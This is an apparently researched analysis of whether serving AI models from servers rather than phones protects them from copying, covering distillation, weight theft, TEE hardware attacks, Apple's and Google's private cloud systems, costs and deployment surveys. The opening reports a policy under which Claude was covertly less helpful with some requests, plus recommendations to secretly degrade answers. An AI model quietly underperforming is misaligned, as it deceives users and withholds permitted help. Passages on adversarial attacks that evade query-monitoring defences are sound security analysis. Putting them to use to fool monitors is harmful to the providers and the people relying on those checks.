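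The burden falls partly on honest customers. Many programs edit earlier parts of a conversation for good reasons, such as to shorten it, and Anthropic acknowledges that some developers will have to change their software.

The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to spoil their training data without alerting them. But the provider might also give worse answers to innocent customers, who wouldn't know to complain. Anthropic faced an outcry in 2026 over a related policy, under which Claude would, without telling the user, be less helpful with some requests about developing advanced language models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reports that Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible.

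### Breaking into the provider

None of these controls helps if someone takes the weights from the server. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examined this risk in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which identifies 38 ways to attack an AI company, including hacking, bribing employees and entering the building. The report also defines five levels of security. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and most insiders, and the fifth should stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them. RAND concluded that protection against such states would require much more investment over several years.

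One of its main recommendations is to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can reach them. A company that ships its model in an app gives every user a copy. If the model runs on a server instead, perhaps a few dozen employees can reach the weights, and the company can check who they are and record what they do.

A single successful break-in to a central store may expose everything in it, including the company's unreleased models and its customers' data. A central store is therefore worth far more effort to attack than any one phone. A small company may also guard its servers badly, or rent them from a cloud company and depend on that company's staff.

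Large models are harder to steal from a server because they take longer to copy out. If the provider limits outgoing traffic to 1 MB per second, sending out a model with 200 billion 4-bit weights (100 GB) would take about 28 hours, which is long enough for someone to notice. A 1.5 GB phone model would take only 25 minutes. The models that could run on either a device or a server are small, so a traffic limit protects them least.

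Insiders are a risk. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The files mainly described Google's chips and data centres, not a model's weights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an outside hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

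Two well-known leaks of weights involved copies that the owner had given to other people. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA models online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, a version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. These leaks are only weak evidence that servers are safer, because a company may never discover a theft from its servers, or may keep it quiet.

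### Physical attacks in the data centre

A provider can run its model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server, so that even the cloud company's administrators can't read the weights. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that could let someone with physical access to the machine defeat this protection.

The Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks all require someone to attach hardware between the processor and its memory. The parts for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the other two cost under $1,000. Between them, the attacks worked against the main protection systems that Intel and AMD sell for servers. TEE.fail worked even with DDR5, the current type of server memory. It also let an attacker make an unprotected machine look protected, which undermined the checks customers use before trusting Nvidia's protected GPUs with their data.

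Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise their products will resist physical attacks of this kind. The researchers extracted secret keys and did not try to steal a model, but those keys keep the weights private.

For most providers, these attacks are not a good reason to avoid servers. The attacker would have to get into a guarded building, or already work there, and tamper with the right machine. The attacks matter more to a company that rents servers from someone it doesn't trust, because that is the situation TEEs were meant to make safe.

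### Fooling a remote model

An attacker can still look for adversarial examples by querying a model on a server, but the queries cost money. A single step on a 224 by 224 image takes about 150,000 queries, which would cost $75 at $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the minimum price Google set in 2016. More efficient methods need far fewer queries, but they usually still involve sending many similar images.

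A provider can look for this by comparing each new input with earlier ones and rejecting it if it is too similar, as several published defences do. These defences work well against ordinary attacks. But in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) adapted the attacks to avoid detection, which raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on several sets of images. Carlini and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt that monitoring can reliably stop model extraction either.

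An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts, as the distillers did. To detect this, the provider has to compare requests from all its customers, and Carlini and colleagues warn that storing and pooling those requests creates privacy risks.

The published evidence therefore suggests that monitoring catches careless attackers and makes attacks require more resources, but doesn't stop an attacker who knows how it works. But these were laboratory tests, and a real provider could make it harder for attackers to adapt by keeping its methods secret, changing them without warning and banning accounts.

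Monitoring can't help if the attacker never practises on the real model. Someone who guesses which public model the provider started from can make adversarial examples on a similar one and send only the finished image. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, such images worked far less often than images made with the real weights. Moving the model to a server prevents the more effective attack, which needs those weights, but doesn't prevent this one.

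The table compares a typical model in an app with the same model on a competently run server.

| | On the device | On a server |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Any user may be able to take one from storage or memory. Encryption and TEEs make this harder. | Someone has to break in or have inside access. Nobody has shown how to get a whole large model through queries. |
| Working copies | A copier can use the weights directly, or train an imitation with unlimited free queries. | A copier can still train an imitation, but has to pay for queries and avoid being banned. |
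| Adversarial examples | The attacker can calculate them from the weights and practise unseen. | The attacker has to use queries or a similar public model, which is slower or less reliable. |
| Detection | The owner usually sees nothing until a copy appears in public. | The provider can see every query and may spot a pattern, but skilled attackers can hide. |
| Repair | Users have to install an update, and old copies keep working. | The provider can replace the model for everyone at once, but can't recall stolen weights or finished imitations. |

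## What does remote inference cost, and does the risk of copying decide where models run?

A server protects a model's weights better than a phone does, but the provider has to pay for computation that users' phones would otherwise do. Users also have to send their data to the server and wait for an answer. An owner worried about copying might accept these drawbacks, but a model's size seems to decide where it runs far more often than the risk of copying does.

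### Speed, battery life and connections

Moving a model to a server can make it slower or faster. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. PrismML (2026), a company that compresses language models, reports that its 27-billion-weight model, Bonsai 27B, generates 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro and 87 on Apple's M5 Max, a laptop chip. At those speeds, a 300-token answer would take about 27 seconds on the phone and about 3.5 seconds on a server as fast as the laptop chip. The server would still be much faster if the network added a full second.

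Remote inference is often too slow for small models that analyse live video. At 30 frames per second, an app has 33 milliseconds for each frame, and a mobile connection often takes longer than that just to carry a message to a server and back. Sun and colleagues give live object detection as an example of a task that remote inference can't do well.

The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* describes PrismML's argument that local models suit agents, programs that call a model hundreds of times in a row to finish a task. On a server, every call adds some network delay. If an agent makes 300 calls of 100 tokens each, and the network adds a tenth of a second per call, the delay totals 30 seconds. Generating the 30,000 tokens would take about 6 minutes at the laptop chip's speed and 45 minutes at the phone's, so for a model this large, the phone's slowness matters far more than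 the network delay.

The agent would also use nearly half the phone's battery, based on a test reported by The Decoder in which the phone generated about 672 tokens for each percentage point of charge. Twenty answers of 300 tokens would use about 9%. The phone also slowed down slightly after a little over five minutes because the chip was throttling. PrismML argues for local models partly on the grounds that each extra call costs nothing, but that is true only for the developer. The user loses battery life and pays for the electricity, though a full charge costs less than a cent.

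Users also usually have to download a local model. Separate Concerns warns that few people will install an app whose model is too big to download comfortably. At 50 megabits per second, the 3.9 GB version of Bonsai 27B would take more than ten minutes. Phone makers can avoid the download by preinstalling a model, but other developers can't.

A local model's clearest advantage is that it works without a connection. Losing the connection is a nuisance for someone summarising a recording, who can try again later. It is much worse for someone using an app to read medicine labels abroad, and unacceptable for a car that has to brake. A remote model also stops working for everyone if the provider's servers fail or the company closes the service.

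### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

With a local model, users' data can stay on their phones, so there is no central store for an attacker to break into. A server normally needs unencrypted access to the data it processes. Messaging services can use end-to-end encryption to hide messages from the company that carries them, because the company only has to pass them on. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a server running a model cannot do the same, since the model needs the unencrypted request.

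An ordinary provider can promise not to keep requests, but outsiders have no good way to check. An update might start recording them by accident, or an administrator repairing a fault might copy them. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, the system that runs its larger models, so that even its own staff can't read the requests. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone connects through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
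2. Apple's system offers the phone a small group of servers, without knowing whose phone it is.
3. Each server provides an attestation, which is signed evidence from its hardware of the software it is running. The phone rejects any server whose software isn't in a public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has accepted can read it.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It also changes the encryption keys for its storage at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

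The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging. If someone still compromises a server, the relay and the small groups of servers limit the attacker to a small share of all requests and prevent them from choosing whose requests they get.

Outsiders can check much of this. Apple promised to publish every version of the software it uses, along with tools for running it on a Mac, and to pay people who find serious flaws. Nobody can remove an entry from the public log without others noticing. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after an entry appears to publish the software, so a new version could handle requests for weeks before researchers see it.

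Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher inspecting the system with Apple's tools found a flaw that undermined its privacy guarantees, and that the researcher received $150,000. This shows that the guarantees can fail and that outsiders can discover the failure, which most cloud services don't allow.

Users still have to trust Apple's hardware, because inspecting the published software can't reveal a hidden function in a chip. Apple takes detailed images of the components before sealing each server, and a third-party observer monitors the checks in the data centre. Apple (2025) has also published a standard assurance report on its controls over the system that prepares the servers. These measures make it harder for outsiders to tamper with the servers, but they offer less reassurance to someone who distrusts Apple itself.

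Whether Apple can keep its promise not to retain data also depends on what it uses the servers for. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an analysis by a security firm, points out that Apple can keep the promise for inference but not for training, since a model trained on users' data retains some information from it. Apple's description mentions only inference.

### Moving Apple's system to Google's servers

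In June 2026, Apple announced that some of its most demanding features would run in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says these servers use Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple still controls the software, and its phones will trust only software Apple has approved.

Users now have to rely on more companies' hardware, some of it with known weaknesses. The physical attacks on server memory published in 2025 affected Intel's protection and the checks on Nvidia's. Apple says it doesn't rely on these protections alone. It keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and it can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed. For components that could leak user data, it also requires evidence from security hardware made by at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest vendor shouldn't be able to fake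 the evidence.

Google Cloud says it worked with Apple on open-source software for the machines that host the system, so that outsiders can inspect that layer too. But Apple planned to introduce the full protections gradually over the summer, so early users did not have all of them. Christoffel (2026) reports in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that Apple added a notice for these features in July.

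### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar system for its own phones in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes the system as a way to process data that users might expect to stay on the device. According to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device level privacy*, the first features to use it were Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on the Pixel 10, and Recorder, which summarises recordings.

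Like Apple, Google hides the phone's internet address behind an outside relay, separates the user's identity from the request and deletes the data afterwards. The main difference is that an iPhone compares a server's software with a public log, while a phone using Google's service relies on Google's own check of the server. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that the phone checks whether the server holds a secret key, which Google's internal systems release only to servers they have approved.

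Google publishes a digest of each program the servers run. A digest is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Someone who has a copy of the program can check that it matches the published digest, but the digest doesn't reveal what the program does. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations but had not yet done so.

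Google paid the security firm NCC Group for an outside review. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises 100 days of work by the firm's consultants. The consultants found that, under certain conditions, the timing of messages through the relay might reveal who sent a request, but they rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users makes it difficult to match a request to its sender. The review didn't cover the AMD hardware protection that part of the system depends on, or the phone apps that use the system.

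Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against Google as a whole. Google designs the chips that process the unencrypted data and runs the central service that approves the servers, so it could expose the data if it chose to. They considered this unavoidable, because a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks that current methods can perform on encrypted data.

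The same reasoning applies to Apple, which uses its own chips. Apple's public log would make a dishonest change to the software much easier to detect, but both companies still receive the data, which they would not if the model ran locally.

These systems also make it harder to catch people copying a model through its answers. Anthropic detected copiers by connecting accounts, payments and similar prompts. A provider loses most of that evidence if its system is designed not to know who sent a request and to delete the request after answering. Google can still limit how much each device uses the service, because a separate server checks the device before issuing an anonymous token. But Google would struggle to notice that a thousand devices were sending parts of one large set of questions.

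### When is a server worth the money?

A developer who runs a model on a server pays more as the number of users grows, whereas extra requests cost the developer nothing when the model runs on the device. The calculation below is only an illustration, with assumed usage, costs and probabilities.

If each user makes 20 requests a day and each request costs the provider $0.0001, the lowest price BigML charged in 2016, one user costs $0.73 a year and 100,000 users cost $73,000.

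Suppose also that copying would cost the owner $772,040, the estimated cost of developing a face recognition model. If the chance of this loss in a year is 30% with the model on phones and 5% on a server, the server reduces the expected loss by 25% of $772,040, or $193,010, which is well above the bill of $73,000. With a million users, however, the bill is $730,000, and the server costs far more than it saves.

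In general, the server is worth it when

N × c < (p₁ − p₂) × L

where N is the number of users, c is the yearly cost of serving one user, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of the loss on the device and on the server, and L is the size of the loss. With the numbers above, the two sides are equal at about 264,000 users. That figure changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Users at which the bill equals the expected saving |
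|---|---|
| None | 264,000 |
| Each request costs $0.001 | 26,000 |
| Each user makes 2 requests a day | 2.6 million |
| The loss would be $5 million | 1.7 million |
| Encryption has already cut the risk on the device to 15% | 106,000 |
| The 30% and 5% are chances over three years, not one | 88,000 |

The encryption row matters because a model kept on the device would usually have some protection. If a cheap measure such as encryption removes half the risk of copying, moving the model to a server can remove only the other half.

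The probabilities are the least certain numbers, since nobody knows how often people copy models. The loss from a copied model is also uncertain, because it may be much more or less than the cost of developing the model.

The loss probably also grows with the number of users, since a popular app has more income to lose, so it helps to calculate the loss per user. A server that costs $0.73 per user and cuts the risk of copying by 25 percentage points is worth it if copying would cost the owner more than $2.92 per user. A subscription app could easily lose that much, but a free app that earns a few cents from each user would not.

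An owner might also choose a server for benefits outside this calculation, such as faster repairs, and a paying customer might not notice an extra 6 cents a month. A company therefore can't decide from these figures alone, but they suggest that preventing copying alone rarely justifies a server for a cheap, heavily used model.

### Where app developers put their models

If the risk of copying decided where models ran, the most valuable and sensitive ones should be on servers. Sun and colleagues surveyed 46,753 Android apps and counted how many ran models on the device and how many ran them on servers.

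| Store | Apps using remote models | Apps using on-device models | Apps using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 1,186 | 1,131 | 153 |
| Tencent My App | 118 | 159 | 23 |
| Google Play | 37 | 178 | 6 |
| Total | 1,341 | 1,468 | 182 |

The 182 apps that used both are presumably also in the other two columns, which would make 2,627 different apps. On Google Play, nearly five times as many apps used on-device models as remote ones. The overall totals for the two arrangements are about equal mostly because of one Chinese store.

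Of the 1,341 apps with remote models, 1,075 used them for language or speech and 266 for images, such as reading text or recognising landmarks. The security-critical models that the researchers found, such as those for recognising faces or checking for a live person, ran on the device, even though suppliers charged up to $200,000 a year for such models and a copy could help someone fool them. If the risk of copying decided where models run, these would have been on servers. Sun and colleagues suggest that speed mattered more for these tasks, and that developers chose remote models for other tasks because they were easier to add to an app.

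But the survey detected remote models by looking for software from Google, Amazon and Baidu, so it missed every company that ran a model on its own servers. Those companies are the most likely to have chosen a server to protect their weights. A developer who uses Google's speech service has no weights to protect because the model belongs to Google.

The counts show that many owners of expensive, sensitive models accepted the risk of copying, but not how many owners keep models on servers because they fear it.

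### What companies say about copying

Google's advice to developers treats copying as a tolerable risk. *Use a custom TensorFlow Lite model with Flutter*, part of the documentation for Google's app-building service Firebase, warns developers that anybody could in theory copy a model from a device, but says most models are so specialised, and so hard to read after optimisation, that the risk is similar to a competitor taking apart the app's code.

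*How Should you Protect your Machine Learning Models and IP?* (Warden, 2022) similarly recommends treating model files like compiled programs, which software companies routinely give to customers, and training data like source code, which they keep secret. Warden, an engineer who has worked extensively on models for edge devices, also doubts that a competitor could easily copy a feature just because its model file is available.

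The comparison makes sense for a rival who wants to improve a model, since that usually takes the training data. It is less reassuring if someone only wants to use the model. DeMistify could reuse the models in 83% of the apps its developers tried, so optimisation seems to hinder copying less than Google's documentation suggests.

Apple lets app developers encrypt their Core ML models. This is evidence that Apple thinks copying warrants some protection, but the encryption is for models that stay on the device.

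Apple says it built Private Cloud Compute for features that need larger models, and Google says its more advanced features need the computing power of larger models in the cloud. Neither company presents its servers as a way to keep model weights secret.

Companies may have motives they don't advertise, so it helps to look at what they ship. Apple puts a proprietary language model with 20 billion weights on its most capable devices. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple custom-built its 2026 models and trained them by distillation from Google's Gemini models. Google sends Gemini Nano to computers that run Chrome. These models must have cost far more than $772,040 to develop, yet both companies put the weights on machines that other people control.

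### Is size the real reason?

The largest models may stay on servers only because they don't fit on edge devices. This is hard to test with proprietary models, since the largest are also the most valuable to copy. Public models are a better test because their owners have already released the weights.

Bonsai 27B is a compressed version of Qwen3.6 27B, a public model from Alibaba. PrismML says models of this size previously belonged in the cloud. Fear of copying can't have kept Qwen3.6 27B there, since anyone could download it. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up 54 GB, and The Decoder reports that even standard compression leaves about 18 GB. A single app on an iPhone with 12 GB of memory can use only about 6 GB.

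In July 2026, PrismML reduced the model to 3.9 GB by storing each weight in about one bit, which allows only two values. A second version allows three values and is more accurate. The Decoder gives the scores from PrismML's own 15 tests.

| Version | Size | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 GB | 85.0 |
| Three values per weight | 5.9 GB | 80.5 |
| Two values per weight | 3.9 GB | 76.1 |
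| Same model, conventional compression | 9.4 GB | 72.7 |

PrismML says the smallest version keeps more than 90% of the original's performance, but its score of 76.1 is 89.5% of the original's 85.0. The result is still impressive, because the model is less than half the size of the conventionally compressed one and scores higher. It is almost as good as the original at mathematics and coding, but noticeably worse at understanding images, following instructions and using tools. Quartz's *PrismML says it compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54GB to under 4GB* adds that the models lose factual knowledge sooner than reasoning or coding ability.

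Compression like this weakens the claim that a model of 27 billion weights has to run on a server, but not the claim that the largest models do. At the same rate, 200 billion weights would take about 28 GB, several times what an iPhone app can use. Developers also can't count on phones gaining enough memory soon. Separate Concerns notes that memory has become expensive, and that Google's Pixel 11 Pro has less of it than the Pixel 10 Pro.

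A model that fits in memory can still be too slow or use too much power. At 11 tokens per second, with the battery losing about one percentage point a minute, many people would prefer a server for long answers. They might well accept the slower local model for a short private question or on a plane.

As compression improves, it should become easier to tell why owners keep models on servers. If a company's model would run well on phones and the company still keeps it on a server, size can't be the reason. The risk of copying might not be the reason either, since the company might want to charge for each request, change the model often or control how people use it.

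So far, Apple seems to be moving toward running more of its AI on devices. *Apple eyes PrismML’s on-device AI for the iPhone* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple was in early talks with PrismML and that the technology could help Apple keep more of Siri's work off the cloud. PrismML's chief executive said it was unclear where the talks would lead, and Apple did not comment. But if copying were Apple's main worry, it would have little reason to look for ways to put larger models on its customers' phones.

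### Using both

Many products now combine a small local model with a larger remote one. Apple spreads its 2026 models across the device, its own cloud system and Google's servers, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s new Foundation Models explained*. Google's phones use local models and send harder tasks to Private AI Compute.

Other developers can build on the same arrangement. *What's New in Apple's Foundation Models Framework at WWDC 2026* describes a single interface that lets an app use Apple's local model, Apple's server models, or outside models such as Claude and Gemini. The local model works offline and has no per-token charge. Developers who use any of these models have no weights of their own at stake, so the risk of copying falls on the model's supplier.

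Splitting the work between phones and a server can greatly reduce the server bill. In the illustration above, serving a million users costs $730,000 a year. If phones handled 80% of the requests and each remaining request still cost $0.0001, the bill would fall to $146,000, which is less than the expected saving of $193,010. But the saving would be that large only if the server protected everything worth copying. A copier could still take the local model, so splitting works best when most of the value is in the remote one.

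The local model may also reveal something about the larger one. If a company trains the small model to imitate the large one, a thief who copies it gets some of the large model's abilities in compact form. An attacker might also use the small model as a stand-in for the server's model when preparing adversarial examples, although these would work less often than ones made with the large model's own weights.

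A security check can be divided between phone and server according to which part makes the decision, rather than which part is harder. A bank's app could use a local model to help the customer hold the camera at the right distance, which needs an immediate response, and then send one image or a short video to a server that decides whether to accept it. Someone who copied the local model would get a model for positioning faces, and a second's delay at the end of the check would hardly matter. But the check would need a connection, and images of the customer's face would have to leave the phone.
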